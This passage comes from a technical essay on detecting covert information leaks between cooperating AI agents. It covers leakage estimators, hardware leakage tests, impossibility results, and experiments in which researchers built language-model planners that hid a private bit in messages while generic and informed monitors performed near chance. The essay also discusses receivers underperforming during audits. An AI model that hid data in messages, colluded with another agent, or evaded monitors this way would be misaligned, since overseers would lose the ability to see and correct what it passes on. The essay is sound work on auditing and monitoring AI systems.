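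*LeakWatch* (Chothia, Kawamoto and Novakovic, 2014) describes a tool that runs a Java program repeatedly until it has enough data. The analyst marks which values are secret and which an attacker can observe. The tool then collects at least four runs for every combination of secret and observation, and continues until the estimate of mutual information stops changing. By this rule, the larger Mixminion experiment would have needed about 10,500 runs, slightly more than it had.

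LeakWatch also loads a fresh copy of the program for every run so that stored values can't carry over. A tester of AI agents similarly needs to reset memories, shared files and caches between trials. Otherwise the secret from one trial could affect messages in the next, and the trials would not be independent.

In one demonstration, four diners use a protocol meant to reveal whether one of them paid the bill, but not who. The contents of their announcements don't reveal the payer's identity. But the payer has to send payment details to the waiter first, so they tend to announce late. From the announcements and their order, LeakWatch estimated a leak of 1.15 of 2 possible bits. A tester who recorded only the contents of each announcement would have found no leak, so the trials need to save everything the receiver can observe.

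The demonstration also reports a min-entropy leakage of 0.47 bits, but this figure and the mutual information estimate can't both be correct for the same system. When all secrets are equally likely, mutual information never exceeds min-entropy leakage, as the earlier table illustrates for a fair bit. The estimates came from different numbers of runs (2,600 and 6,080), and the program's timing may have changed between them, but the gap is too large to ignore. Calculating both measures from the same trials is an easy way to catch such errors.

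Chothia and colleagues made every diner wait 100 milliseconds before announcing, then wrote that 5,700 runs confirmed there was no leakage. Under the tool's rule, the runs showed only that the estimated leakage was consistent with zero. An upper limit in bits would have shown how large a leak could remain.

F-BLEAU trains nearest-neighbour decoders and a count-based decoder on part of the data, then measures their error on the rest. When the set of possible outputs is finite, the error of these decoders approaches the lowest possible error as the training data grow. The nearest-neighbour decoders can learn much faster than the count-based one when similar outputs tend to come from the same secret. In one simulated system with 100 secrets and 10,000 outputs, the counting method needed 35,016 examples to get within 5% of the correct error rate, while the nearest-neighbour method needed 333.

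Similarity can also mislead a decoder. Cherubin and colleagues built a system in which neighbouring outputs always came from different secrets. On that system, counting needed fewer examples than the nearest-neighbour methods, some of which temporarily did worse than random guessing. The researchers therefore recommend trying several estimators. For messages between agents, these could include decoders that compare wording, length, order and timing.

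When a tester tries several decoders, a claim that a leak exists needs either fresh data or the same kind of correction as a test of many rewordings. To support a claim of absence, the tester can calculate a 95% upper bound on each decoder's success rate and report the largest. The largest bound is at least as high as the bound for the best decoder in the set, so it covers that decoder's true success rate at least 95% of the time.

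Cherubin and colleagues tested F-BLEAU on passports with added delays. For two of the four passports, leakiEst found no evidence of a leak, but F-BLEAU's decoders identified the passport 51% and 54% of the time. The researchers took this as proof that an attack with those success rates exists, but their dataset was too small to support the 51% figure. They used a quarter of about 1,000 examples for scoring, so chance alone would move a single result by about 3 points. They averaged the results of 100 random splits, but the splits reused the same examples, so the results weren't independent. Even 1,000 independent guesses would have a standard error of 1.6 points, which makes 54% suggestive but leaves 51% indistinguishable from guessing.

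F-BLEAU doesn't provide confidence intervals, but a tester can calculate an exact interval for a trained decoder's success rate from a single scoring set. That interval applies to the tested decoder, not to the best possible one. Scoring also uses only part of the data, so a tester who reserves a quarter of the trials for scoring needs 2,480 trials to score 620.

### What happened when hardware tests passed devices by default

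Engineers who test encryption hardware have worked on a similar problem for years. A chip's power consumption can depend on the data it processes, so an attacker who measures it may recover the secret key. The most widely used test is Test Vector Leakage Assessment (TVLA). An engineer makes many recordings of the chip's power consumption, called traces, some with one fixed input and others with random inputs. The engineer then uses Welch's t-test to compare the average power consumption of the two groups at every point in time. This is done with two separate sets of data. The chip fails if both sets show a significant difference in the same direction at the same point, and otherwise it passes.

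A chip can pass TVLA because it doesn't leak or because the test was too weak to detect the leak. *How (not) to Use Welch's T-test in Side-Channel Security Evaluations* (Standaert, 2017) notes that people sometimes treat TVLA as a pass-fail test of whether a device is "safe" without clearly defining the word.

The international standard ISO/IEC 17825:2016 made a version of TVLA its only required test for one major class of these attacks on common kinds of encryption. It required 10,000 traces for security level 3 and 100,000 for level 4. Whitnall and Oswald (2019) calculated in *A Critical Analysis of ISO 17825* that if the two averages differ by 0.01 standard deviations, a single test with these sample sizes has only 7% power at level 3 and 35% at level 4.

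To find out which differences an attacker can use, Whitnall and Oswald attacked three real devices and measured the differences at points where the attack recovered part of the key. The smallest were around 0.04 standard deviations. Detecting a difference that small with 95% power takes 32,487 traces, so a test with level 3's 10,000 traces would miss it about half the time. Other researchers have attacked protected chips with up to 500 million traces, which suggests that attackers can use much smaller differences too. Detecting a difference of 0.001 standard deviations with 95% power takes nearly 52 million traces.

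The standard's procedure could pass leaking devices, and it also made false alarms likely. TVLA's original threshold gave each test a false-alarm rate of about 0.001%, but the standard raised the rate to 5%. At that rate, with 600 points in a trace, a chip with no leak is more likely than not to fail at some point, even though a failure counts only if two sets of data agree.

More traces would not fix the test's limited coverage, because it checks only for differences in averages, and only for a few choices of input and key. A leak test for agents could have the same gap. Suppose a planner writes messages of medium length when the private bit is 0, and a mixture of very short and very long ones when it is 1. The average length could be the same for both values, yet a decoder could read the bit from the length of each message. In *A Cautionary Note Regarding the Usage of Leakage Detection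 Tests* (2019), Whitnall and Oswald also say that no evaluation can cover every possibility. Their critique concerns the 2016 standard, and ISO/IEC has since published a second edition, *Testing methods for the mitigation of non-invasive attack classes against cryptographic modules* (2024).

### Using confidence intervals to assert absence

*Confident Leakage Assessment* (Bache, Plump and Güneysu, 2018) replaces TVLA's pass-by-default rule with confidence intervals and claims that its method can detect leakage and "also assert its absence". *Assessment and Prevention of Side-Channel Leakage* (Bache, 2021) explains the procedure more fully. The tester first chooses an allowable level of leakage, then calculates an interval for the difference in averages at every point in time. The device fails if any interval lies entirely above the allowable level, and passes if every interval lies entirely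 below it. The tester keeps measuring until one of these happens.

This rule resembles a one-sided equivalence test, with the allowable level as the margin. A pass means only that the difference in averages is smaller than the margin, so "absence" overstates the result. A pass also does not rule out leaks that leave the averages unchanged, unless the tester also analyzes other features of the data, as Bache does.

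Checking many points requires wider intervals, just as trying many rewordings requires stricter tests. Bache uses the Šidák correction, which sets the error rate for each of k intervals at

1 − (1 − α)^(1/k)

where α is the error rate for all of them together. With 1,000 points and α = 1%, each interval has to have an error rate of about 0.001%. Repeated checking over time causes a similar problem. Someone who recalculates a 95% interval after every batch of trials has a greater than 5% chance that at least one of them misses the true value. A tester who wants to stop as soon as the result is clear should therefore plan the number of checks and widen the intervals accordingly.

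The same rule works for decoders. The tester sets an allowable advantage. The agents fail if any decoder's interval lies entirely above it, and pass if every decoder's interval lies entirely below it.

Kario (2025) applies a similar criterion to timing leaks in encryption software such as OpenSSL. The statistical test has to find no difference, and the 95% confidence interval for the average difference has to be smaller than one processor clock cycle. If the interval is wider, the tester collects more data. One clock cycle is a sensible margin because it comes from how processors work and not from the sample size. But the average difference can be small even when a few runs have large delays. For example, ten extra cycles in one run out of twenty add only half a cycle to the average.

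## What no finite set of trials can rule out

The upper limits on leakage in the previous section assumed that the tested decoder was about as good as the best possible one. More trials can't justify that assumption. A decoder that beats chance on fresh messages by more than luck can explain shows that the messages leak, but if it fails, the trials only bound what that decoder can extract. A different decoder might still recover the private bit every time.

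### Messages that never repeat

A thought experiment shows how large the undetected leak can be. Leave the route aside and suppose that the planner has 2⁴⁰ possible messages (about 1.1 trillion), all equally likely. A writer who makes 40 independent choices between two phrasings has that many. Compare two planners:

- The *independent planner* picks a message at random, whatever the private bit.
- The *table planner* has a fixed table that assigns half of the messages to 0 and half to 1, at random. It picks at random among the messages assigned to its private bit.

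The independent planner leaks nothing, but the table planner leaks the full bit. An executor with a copy of the table recovers that bit every time.

A tester without the table runs n trials and records each private bit and message. Because the assignment was random, each new message is equally likely to be any of the unseen ones, whichever bit it stands for. The same is true of the independent planner, so as long as no message repeats, the two planners produce data with exactly the same distribution.

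With n trials and N possible messages, the chance that any message repeats is about n² / (2N), which is about 0.005% for 10,000 trials and 2⁴⁰ messages. A test that clears the independent planner 95% of the time therefore clears the table planner at least 94.99% of the time, averaged over all possible tables.

Upper confidence bounds have the same problem. A 95% bound that is valid for every planner has to be at least 1 bit in 95% of experiments on a table planner. The data from the independent planner look the same, so the bound has to be at least 1 bit almost as often there. The tester could have given that bound without running a trial, since the private state contains only 1 bit.

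Repeats do appear eventually. When a message repeats, the two private bits always match under the table planner but match only half the time under the independent one. As few as five repeats would be significant if all of them matched. The number of trials needed to see about five repeats is √(10N):

| Two-way choices in each message | Possible messages | Trials for about five repeats |
|---|---|---|
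| 20 | 1 million | 3,200 |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 3.3 million |
| 60 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 3.4 billion |
| 80 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 3.5 trillion |

Real messages are not equally likely, and a tester can measure leakage in the common ones. But if 30% of trials produce messages that never recur, those messages could still leak an average of up to 0.3 bits per message across all trials.

The argument does not show that such leaks are likely. Two agents would need to share the equivalent of an enormous table, and a tester who guessed the right table would find the leak within a few trials. But trials alone can't rule out such a leak, so a developer who rules it out is relying on some other belief about the agents.

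### Limits on any estimator

Cherubin and colleagues similarly conclude that, for leakage estimators in general, there is no guarantee of how close a decoder's error will be to the lowest possible after a given number of trials. They apply David Wolpert's "no free lunch" theorem, which concerns a learning method's errors on cases absent from its training data. If every possible relation between secrets and messages is given equal weight, all methods have the same expected error on those cases, and random guessing does as well as any. A decoder that works by counting, for example, has to fall back on the best blind guess for a message it has never seen.

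Equal weighting is arguably unrealistic, because most of the relations in that average are as patternless as the random table, and leaks from language models may well be more orderly. That expectation is reasonable, but it is an assumption about language models, and anyone who relies on it has to defend it.

When the private state is large, proving that a leak is large can also be difficult. McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, considered any method that calculates a lower bound on mutual information from N samples and is right 99% of the time for every possible distribution. They proved that, for 50 samples or more, the bound will be at most

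2 ln N + 5

at least 96% of the time, however large the true value. The units are nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. With 10,000 samples, the ceiling is about 34 bits. Certifying a leak of 100 bits would take more than 90 trillion samples.

Their proof also depends on whether values repeat in the sample. If the rarer values never recur, the sample looks like one from a distribution whose number of values is roughly proportional to N². Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of either variable, and the entropy of that distribution is at most the logarithm of its number of values. McAllester and Stratos also found an error in an earlier theorem, which had stated that far fewer samples were enough for accurate neural-network estimates.

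This ceiling matters for logs from real use, where nobody knows how the secrets are distributed. If such a method gives 30 bits from 10,000 messages, that figure may be low only because the method can't report much more. A tester who sets the secrets knows their distribution and can avoid the ceiling. Suppose the tester draws 100-bit secrets at random and a decoder recovers the secret correctly in all 10,000 scored trials. The tester can conclude with 99% confidence that the messages leak more than 99 bits. If the decoder fails, however, the same number of trials may not rule out a leak of even one bit.

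### Authorised content that never repeats

Leakage is zero exactly when the private state and the message are independent given the authorised content, a property called *conditional independence*. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) proves that no test for this property works in general when the conditioning variable (here, the authorised content) is continuous. If a test has a false-alarm rate of at most 5% for every system without a leak, then it detects any given leak with probability at most 5%, no matter how many trials are run, which is no better than raising the alarm at random 5% of the time.

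Suppose the authorised content includes a temperature reading with so many decimal places that no two records share one. In the logs, the planner's closing phrase always matches the private bit. The planner may be copying the bit, which is a leak of 1 bit. Or the reading's last few digits may determine both the bit and the phrase, in which case the leak is zero because anyone who knows the reading already knows the bit. The tester would need several records with the same reading to tell these cases apart. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (2025) describes this as a blind spot, since every truly dependent case has a conditionally independent counterpart that the test cannot distinguish from it.

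Ordinary independence is easier to test because the tester can shuffle the secrets among the messages, as leakiEst does. Here, shuffling would also break the legitimate link between the reading and the private bit. The difficulty also extends to leaks that are not tiny. Shah and Peters show that valid tests have no power against some dependent distributions, even though these differ from every conditionally independent distribution by at least 1/24 in the probability of some event.

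Weakening the requirement on false alarms helps somewhat. Sutherland (2026), in *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable*, studies tests whose false-alarm rate must settle at 5% for each leak-free system as the sample grows, though no single sample size has to be enough for every system. For any such test, there is still a dependent distribution against which its power stays close to 5%. But Sutherland also constructs a test whose power is always somewhat above 5% and approaches 100% when the dependence exceeds a chosen threshold. However, the tester never knows whether the sample is large enough for the 5% false-alarm rate to hold.

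Trials in which the tester sets the secret avoid this problem. Shah and Peters note that conditional independence is testable when one of the conditional distributions is known, and a coin flip makes the private bit 50–50 whatever the reading. The problem is also avoided when the authorised content has few values, such as 16 routes, because the tester can test each value separately and combine the results. Neither remedy would expose the table planner, though. They control false alarms, but detecting a leak still requires a decoder that can read it.

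### Agents that share a key

Enough trials would expose the table planner, but even unlimited data may not expose agents that share a *key*, which is random information known to both agents but not to the auditor. Pandey and colleagues prove that, in a balanced case, a sender with a fresh key for every message can produce exactly the same joint distribution of private state, message and receiver action as an honest sender. An auditor who knows the private state behind every message therefore sees nothing unusual, yet the receiver can recover the private bit with probability close to 1.

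If K is the key, the result is

I(S; M | A) = 0 while I(S; M, K | A) is close to 1 bit

Neither the message nor the key alone reveals anything about the private bit, but together they nearly determine it. Perfectly secret encryption works the same way.

The fuller definition, I(S; V | A), includes the leak because V covers everything the executor can observe. The auditor measured zero because the list of what the executor knows omitted the key. A tester who had the key could give it to the decoder and run the trials as before. The auditor therefore has to account for any random information that both agents can access, such as a shared file or a common random seed. Where that is impossible, restricting the messages can still help, because Pandey and colleagues' bound for a canonical interface also covers agents that share a key.

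In the model, the receiver's visible action depends only on the message. If the receiver acted on the decoded bit, its behavior would vary with the bit's value, and an auditor who knew the private states could notice.

### Comparing agents that can and cannot decode

Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, use this idea to measure hidden content without decoding it. They compare the receiver with a *sentinel*, a trusted agent of similar ability that doesn't know how to decode the message. Both attempt the same auditing task, with and without the message. If U is an agent's best achievable score, the message's value to that agent is

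value = U(with the message) − U(without it)

The *steganographic gap* is the value to the receiver minus the value to the sentinel. In one experiment, researchers trained models to track the state of a coin using codewords. Seeing the reasoning raised accuracy by 52 points for a receiver that knew all four codewords and by 37 points for a sentinel that knew two. The gap was therefore 15 points, or 0.29 of the value to the receiver. With a sentinel that knew none, that ratio rose to 0.92.

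The gap depends on how useful the hidden content is, so a single decisive bit can produce a large gap even though a long string of irrelevant bits produces none. Anwar and colleagues consider this an advantage because it draws attention to the leaks that matter most. But it also means that even a perfectly measured gap of zero is not evidence of zero leakage.

One reason is that the sentinel may be able to read the leak too. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarise loan applications in which nationality alone determined the correct decision. The model learned to write more negatively about applicants of one nationality than the other. Given the summary, the trained model and an untrained sentinel both predicted decisions with 88% accuracy, so there was no positive gap, even though the summaries carried private information that an overseer would want to know about.

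The same experiment shows how easily a decoder can miss information it has access to. When asked directly for the applicant's nationality, the two models were right only 44% and 46% of the time, and the measured value of the summary was zero. Yet nationality fixed the decision, so anyone who knew that rule could have inferred nationality from the predicted decisions with 88% accuracy.

Anwar and colleagues also prove that a message can have a gap of zero and still carry content that the sentinel cannot read. In one proof, the hidden content is useless until the receiver learns a further fact. For example, it might encode whether the private bit matches a second bit that the receiver will see only after deployment. The gap is zero in an audit without the second bit, but the same message produces a positive gap once that bit is available. Another proof shows that for any finite list of auditing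 tasks, some message has a gap of zero on all of them and a positive gap on a task outside the list.

Each additional task can only reduce the set of hidden contents that escape detection, so a broad set of tasks based on specific threats is worthwhile. But a receiver may deliberately perform badly during the audit, or use the information only after the audit ends. A positive gap can also appear without any hidden content. In one proof, the message is only a noisy hint, which the receiver uses to reach 69% accuracy while a sentinel too weak to use it stays at 50%. A gap that persists across several capable sentinels is stronger evidence.

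The researchers propose the gap partly because rewording is unreliable. They trained a model to mark loan summaries in six ways, two in the formatting, two in the wording and two in the meaning, and a decoder read every mark perfectly. A light rewording reduced accuracy to chance for only one of the six. A more aggressive rewording damaged relevant content in 16% of the summaries, yet the decoder still read the marks in the meaning with at least 95% accuracy. Its accuracy on one of the wording marks fell to 38%, which the paper counts as a large reduction. But if every answer was "accept" or "reject" and the two were equally common, reversing the decoder's answers would give 62% accuracy, so some of the signal probably survived.

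### Assumptions that restore a bound

To get a useful upper bound from trials, a tester has to make an assumption that excludes the table planner. The simplest is that the set of possible messages is small. Messages then repeat often enough for counting to work, and K possible messages can carry at most log₂ K bits. This assumption is highly credible if software enforces the set, but much less so if the tester has merely noticed that the planner tends to use a few standard sentences. If 3,000 trials contain only those sentences, the rule of three bounds the rate of other messages at 0.1%, but only under the conditions of the trials.

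The tester can instead limit the class of receivers and claim only that no decoder in that class can read the secret. Suppose the tester fixes a million decoders in advance and scores them all on 10,000 trials. If none of them works and their guesses are unrelated, the best score will be about 52.4% by chance. The largest 95% upper bound is then about 53.3%, which puts the advantage of every decoder in the class below about 0.033. The class of all possible lookup tables gives no such bound, because when no message repeats, some table fits the whole sample perfectly.

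This assumption is credible only if the real receiver belongs to the class, which can't be determined by ranking receivers by general ability. Anwar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to reason in a cipher and found that sentinels based on GPT-4.1 had smaller gaps than those based on the newer GPT-5. They suggest that models from one family may share tendencies that help with decoding. The class also has to include the receiver's reasoning budget. In the codeword experiment, sentinels made to reason for longer worked out the codewords more often and had smaller gaps. A bound based on today's receiver may therefore fail if developers upgrade the receiver or train the two agents together.

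Smoothness is the assumption that similar messages tend to come from similar private states, which lets a decoder learn about new messages from old ones. It can also help when authorised content, such as a temperature reading, never repeats. The tester treats nearly equal readings as equal and shuffles the private bits within each group. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2026) reviews how smoothness assumptions support such tests. *Testing conditional independence under isotonicity* (2025) instead restricts the shape of the relation between the variables, and the tester has to justify that restriction for the application. Shah and Peters propose predicting the private state and a feature of the message from the authorised content, then checking whether the prediction errors are correlated. Their test needs reasonably accurate predictions, and it can miss a leak that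 reverses direction, such as a phrase that stands for 1 on half the routes and 0 on the rest.

For text, someone also has to define "similar". Ozair, Lynch and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning*, replace mutual information with a measure based on distances between data points, which should need fewer samples. They acknowledge that requiring a known distance may seem like assuming the solution, and they use ordinary geometric distance between images. Messages have no equally natural distance. Whether two reports that differ by one comma are nearly identical depends on how the receiver interprets commas.

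Smoothness is a fairly credible assumption for accidental leaks, such as a planner that writes more formally whenever a record mentions a legal dispute. It is much less credible if training or an attacker has shaped the messages to avoid detection. Pandey and colleagues tested a decoding rule under which two nearly identical messages are as likely to stand for different bits as for the same bit. The rule recovered the private bit in all 8,192 test rounds, while monitors that examined the messages' structure, characters and predictability did no better than chance at distinguishing leaking messages from ones that did not leak.

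## What can be concluded from watching messages alone

In a trial, the tester knows the private bit behind every message. A *passive audit* is an inspection of messages and actions by someone who doesn't know the private state behind each message. Audits of deployed systems are usually passive because giving the auditor the planner's records would disclose the data that the company wants to protect, and network logs don't reliably show which record the planner was reading when it wrote a given message.

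In October 2026, Pandey and colleagues worked out the most that such an audit can establish. They assumed an auditor who knows how often each private state occurs, how an approved planner would respond to it, how the executor reacts to each message, and the exact probability of every message the deployed planner sends. The auditor lacks only a record of which private state accompanied each message. Because the probabilities are exact, even an unlimited log would not remove any doubt that remains.

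### One message distribution, many possible leaks

Suppose a planner has one fair private bit and two closing phrases, and uses phrase A in two-thirds of its messages. The auditor knows how often each bit value and each phrase occurs, but not how often they occur together. Many sets of joint probabilities fit those totals, including these three:

| | No link | Halfway | Strongest link |
|---|---|---|---|
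| Bit 0 with phrase A | 1/3 | 5/12 | 1/2 |
| Bit 0 with phrase B | 1/6 | 1/12 | 0 |
| Bit 1 with phrase A | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| Bit 1 with phrase B | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Leakage | 0 bits | 0.09 bits | 0.46 bits |

In the last column, the bit is always 1 when the message contains phrase B, and it is 0 three times out of four when the message contains phrase A. The auditor sees phrase A in two-thirds of messages in all three cases.

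The general proof has four steps:

1. Every planner has a table of joint probabilities p(s, m) for private states and messages. The totals for each state and each message are the probabilities that the auditor knows.
2. Every table with those totals belongs to some possible planner, namely one that responds to state s by sending message m with probability p(s, m) / p(s). The auditor therefore can't exclude any such table.
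3. If every cell is the product of its two totals, the leakage is zero. Some other table has the highest leakage that the totals allow, called G.
4. Gradually mixing the second table into the first keeps the totals fixed and moves the leakage continuously from 0 to G, so every value in between is possible.

The same distribution of messages can occur with any leakage value from 0 to G. Watching the executor doesn't narrow this range, because in the model the executor responds only to the message. The probabilities of the messages therefore determine the probabilities of its actions.

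Calculating G exactly is computationally hard in general. Known algorithms can approximate it to within one bit, but that is useless when the secret is a single bit. Entropy gives a simpler upper bound, but with free text the auditor can usually conclude from it only that a one-bit secret can't leak more than one bit.

### Matching the messages route by route

An auditor who also has a trusted record of the correct route for each fault can check whether the planner's messages have the approved distribution on each route separately. If they do, the planner also matches the approved planner on every measure of success that depends only on the route and the executor's action.

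Even this check does not determine the leak. Each route has its own table with fixed totals, and Pandey and colleagues prove that a single planner can produce any combination of tables with those totals.

Their example is the one with 16 routes, a coin-flipping planner and a copying planner. They count everything a message reveals about the whole record, including the route. Naming one of 16 equally likely routes reveals log₂ 16 = 4 bits, and copying the private bit into the extra symbol adds a fifth. In their version, the executor's action is to follow the route and repeat the symbol.

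| | Coin-flipping planner | Copying planner |
|---|---|---|
| Correct routes | 100% | 100% |
| Actions that repeat the symbol 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Information about the whole record | 4 bits | 5 bits |
| Leakage beyond the route | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Actions with symbol 1 when the private bit is 1 | 50% | 100% |
| Actions with symbol 1 when the private bit is 0 | 50% | 0% |

An auditor can calculate only the first two rows from the logs. The last two rows show how serious the hidden difference could be. If the executor put a case at the back of the queue whenever it received the symbol 1, the copying planner would delay every customer with a legal dispute and nobody else. The overall share of delayed cases would still be 50%.

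### When the logs settle the matter

The audit does determine the leakage if at least one of two conditions holds on every route:

- The remaining private state is always the same on that route, so there is nothing left to reveal.
- The approved planner always sends the same message on that route, so there is no variation that could carry a secret.

Pandey and colleagues prove that the audit determines the total leakage only in these circumstances. Even with a single route, two kinds of customer and two possible phrasings, the audit can fail to determine it.

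When the conditions almost hold, the interval is narrow. Suppose the planner sends one standard sentence in 99% of messages on a route and something else in 1%. It could then leak at most about 0.01 bits per message, on average, about a fair private bit. Ordinary prose varies much more, so the second condition is realistic mainly where software forces messages into a standard form, as a canonical interface does.

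### An experiment with a small language model

Pandey and colleagues tested leaking planners built on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an open-weight language model. They wrote 64 synthetic fault records, four for each of 16 routes. On every route, two records had a private bit of 0 and two had a 1, so knowing the route did not help predict the bit. In the prompt, they asked for the type of fault, its severity and a one-sentence summary, and forbade any mention of the administrative details. A simple program then used the fault type and severity to choose the route.

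A decoder recovered the private bit from the first leaking planner's messages in all 8,192 held-out rounds. With 95% confidence, the decoder's error rate is below 0.04%, so each message carried at least 0.995 bits on average.

An overseer checking routing accuracy would have seen almost no sign that every message was leaking. The leaking planner routed 98.60% of faults correctly, compared with 98.90% for an honest planner using the same model. The 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 0.65 points to a rise of 0.04, well within the 5-point loss that the researchers had agreed to tolerate. A second set of messages from the honest planner scored 98.69%.

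The researchers then compared several monitors by their AUC, which is the probability that a monitor gives a leaking message a higher score than an ordinary one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 is perfect separation. They later added a second leaking planner designed to preserve the distribution of messages on each route.

| Monitor | AUC, first planner | AUC, distribution-preserving planner |
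|---|---|---|
| Structure of one message | 0.504 | 0.503 |
| Character patterns in one message | 0.490 | 0.490 |
| Predictability of one message | 0.496 | 0.495 |
| Informed monitor, one message | 0.645 | 0.504 |
| Informed monitor, 16 messages | 0.972 | 0.540 |
| Monitor with the true private bits and the code, 16 messages | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The first three monitors are generic and performed close to chance. The predictability monitor flagged 14.26% of leaking messages and 14.06% of ordinary ones. The researchers set its alarm threshold to give a 5% false alarm rate on a sample from which they had removed repeated texts, but the rate was higher on the full set.

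The informed monitor had information about how the first planner's leak changed the message statistics, and it could calculate how likely the honest planner was to write each message for any of the 64 records. It still detected only 8.3% of leaks from single messages, with 4.0% false alarms. Over groups of 16 messages, its AUC was 0.972, but at the chosen threshold it flagged only 36 of 64 leaking groups, along with 1 of 64 ordinary groups. With so few groups, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 7%.

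This monitor worked because the honest planner also revealed private information. Despite the instruction, 18.8% of the honest messages stated at least one administrative detail, and honest messages carried an estimated 0.26 bits of information about the private bit. Pandey and colleagues prove that, for a planner like the first one in a balanced case, the change in the message distribution is proportional to how strongly honest messages already depend on the bit. Making the honest planner reveal less about the bit would therefore make this kind of leak harder to detect.

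A passive audit can catch plain disclosures, since anyone reading the logs could have found the explicitly stated details. But those statements account for at most 0.19 of the 0.26 bits. The rest came from paraphrases the search missed or from subtler differences between messages.

The decoder recovered the bit from the distribution-preserving planner's messages in 97.72% of rounds, and routing accuracy was 98.95%. The informed monitor's AUC over 16 messages fell to 0.540, with an interval from 0.450 to 0.633, which is too wide to show that the monitor was guessing. The theorem is stronger evidence, because no monitor can distinguish two planners whose observable distributions are identical. The experiment shows that a real language model's messages can come close to this condition while still letting the decoder recover the bit in almost every round.

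### Cachin's measure of detectability

The difference between the two leaking planners follows from an older theory of *steganography*, the practice of hiding a message inside an ordinary-looking one. In 1998, Christian Cachin proposed measuring how detectable a hidden message is by the divergence between two distributions. If P(m) is the probability of message m in ordinary use and Q(m) its probability when messages carry hidden content, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is

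D = Σ P(m) · ln [ P(m) / Q(m) ]

The logarithm is positive for messages that are more common in ordinary use and negative for those more common in altered use. D is therefore the average evidence that an ordinary message provides against alteration. *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) summarises Cachin's definition, under which a scheme is ε-secure if D is below ε, and perfectly secure if the two distributions are the same, which makes D zero.

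The divergence matters to an auditor because it limits the best detector that anyone could build, as Barni, Campisi and colleagues (2023), in *Information Forensics and Security*, explain. Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, applies this limit to groups of AI agents:

detection rate ≤ false-alarm rate + √(D / 2)

If D is 0.005, for example, a monitor with 1% false alarms can catch at most 6% of altered messages.

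When messages are independent, their divergences add up, so n messages have a total divergence of n · D and the limit becomes

detection rate ≤ false-alarm rate + √(n · D / 2)

To catch 55% of leaking logs with 5% false alarms, a monitor needs the square root to be at least 0.5, which requires at least 0.5 / D messages. That is 50 messages if D is 0.01 and 5,000 if D is 0.0001. A real monitor may need many more. If D is zero, n · D is zero for any n, so the monitor does no better than chance however many messages it reads.

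The informed monitor's results fit this pattern. Pandey and colleagues used honest messages to estimate that the best possible test of a single message from the first planner could have a detection rate 18.9 percentage points above its false-alarm rate. By the formula above, this requires a divergence of at least 0.07 per message, or about 1.1 over 16 messages. The monitor could therefore identify many of the groups even though the evidence in a single message was too weak to identify it. The second planner's divergence was close to zero, so grouping messages added little.

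An auditor who sees only some of the messages has less evidence to combine. Ghanem shows that observing a quarter of the messages reduces the total divergence to about a quarter, which halves the maximum amount by which a monitor's detection rate can exceed its false-alarm rate.

"Perfect security" also has a weaker meaning that can mislead an overseer. According to *Perfectly Secure Steganography* (Wang and Moulin, 2008), Cachin's definition for long sequences requires only that the average divergence per message tend to zero. The total divergence may still grow. If it grows like the square root of the number of messages, for instance, the average tends to zero while the evidence in the log keeps increasing. A claim that agents are undetectable in this sense therefore doesn't rule out that an auditor with a long enough log could detect them.

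For imperfect schemes, Barni and colleagues describe a *square root law*. To avoid near-certain detection, a sender can increase the total hidden content only in proportion to the square root of the number of messages, so a hundred times as many messages allow only ten times as much hidden content. The law doesn't restrict a sender whose divergence is exactly zero.

Senders who hide information in digital images can't in practice make them statistically identical to ordinary images, because nobody fully knows the distribution of ordinary images. Language models offer less protection, because whoever runs one can sample its ordinary messages at will. The experiment shows how closely a leaking planner can match those messages.

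The auditor may not know what ordinary messages look like. Anwar and colleagues argue that defining a reference distribution for a language model's written reasoning is circular, since someone must first identify examples without hidden content. Normal reasoning also differs between models and training methods, so a reference from one model may not suit another. Asking a second model whether the text looks suspicious isn't a reliable check either, because text with hidden content can look normal and odd wording can be a harmless result of training. Messages about a narrow task such as fault routing may be easier to characterise, but the auditor still needs examples from a planner known not to hide information in its messages.

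Even an exactly computed divergence does not measure leakage. The copying planner has zero divergence from the coin-flipping planner, yet it leaks a full bit. An update that made a planner begin every message with "Hello" could produce a huge divergence without causing any leak. A low divergence means that the messages resemble the reference, which may itself leak, as the honest planner in the experiment did.

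### How far the result reaches

The experiment has different limits from the theorem. It used one small model, a synthetic task with 64 records, and a simple program as the executor. Its confidence intervals describe what would happen if the same model wrote more messages about the same records, so they provide little information about other models or kinds of fault. The researchers built the leak into the software around the model, as an attacker who had compromised the planner could, so the results don't show that language models leak this way on their own.

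The monitors had some advantages they would lack in practice. The informed monitor could compare each message with all 64 possible records, while a company might have millions. It also worked from the model's exact output, not just the text an auditor would see. On the other hand, the researchers tested only a few monitors, and another generic monitor might have detected the first planner.

None of this affects the theorem, which doesn't depend on a particular model. Its main limitation is that it allows the sender to use any rule for choosing a message from a private state, including rules that no trained model would ever follow. The upper end of the interval is therefore the largest leak consistent with the logs, not an estimate of the likely leak. The interval may shrink if a developer can show that the planner can follow only certain rules, but that evidence has to come from the planner's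 design or from tests of the planner, not from the logs.

The theorem also covers only a single round. Secrets that persist over many messages can create patterns across rounds, which may help the monitor or increase the total leak.

The interval is already wide for the experiment's task. Pandey and colleagues estimate that even with the distribution of messages on each route fixed, at least 0.86 of the 1 possible bit could leak. If a developer reported only that the planner's messages matched those of an approved planner, an overseer could conclude almost nothing about how much of that bit had leaked.

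### Spot checks with trusted records

Messages alone don't show which private state goes with each message, but an auditor could learn this for some of them through a spot check. The auditor picks a sample of messages and looks up the records behind them, perhaps on a secure system that the data never leave.

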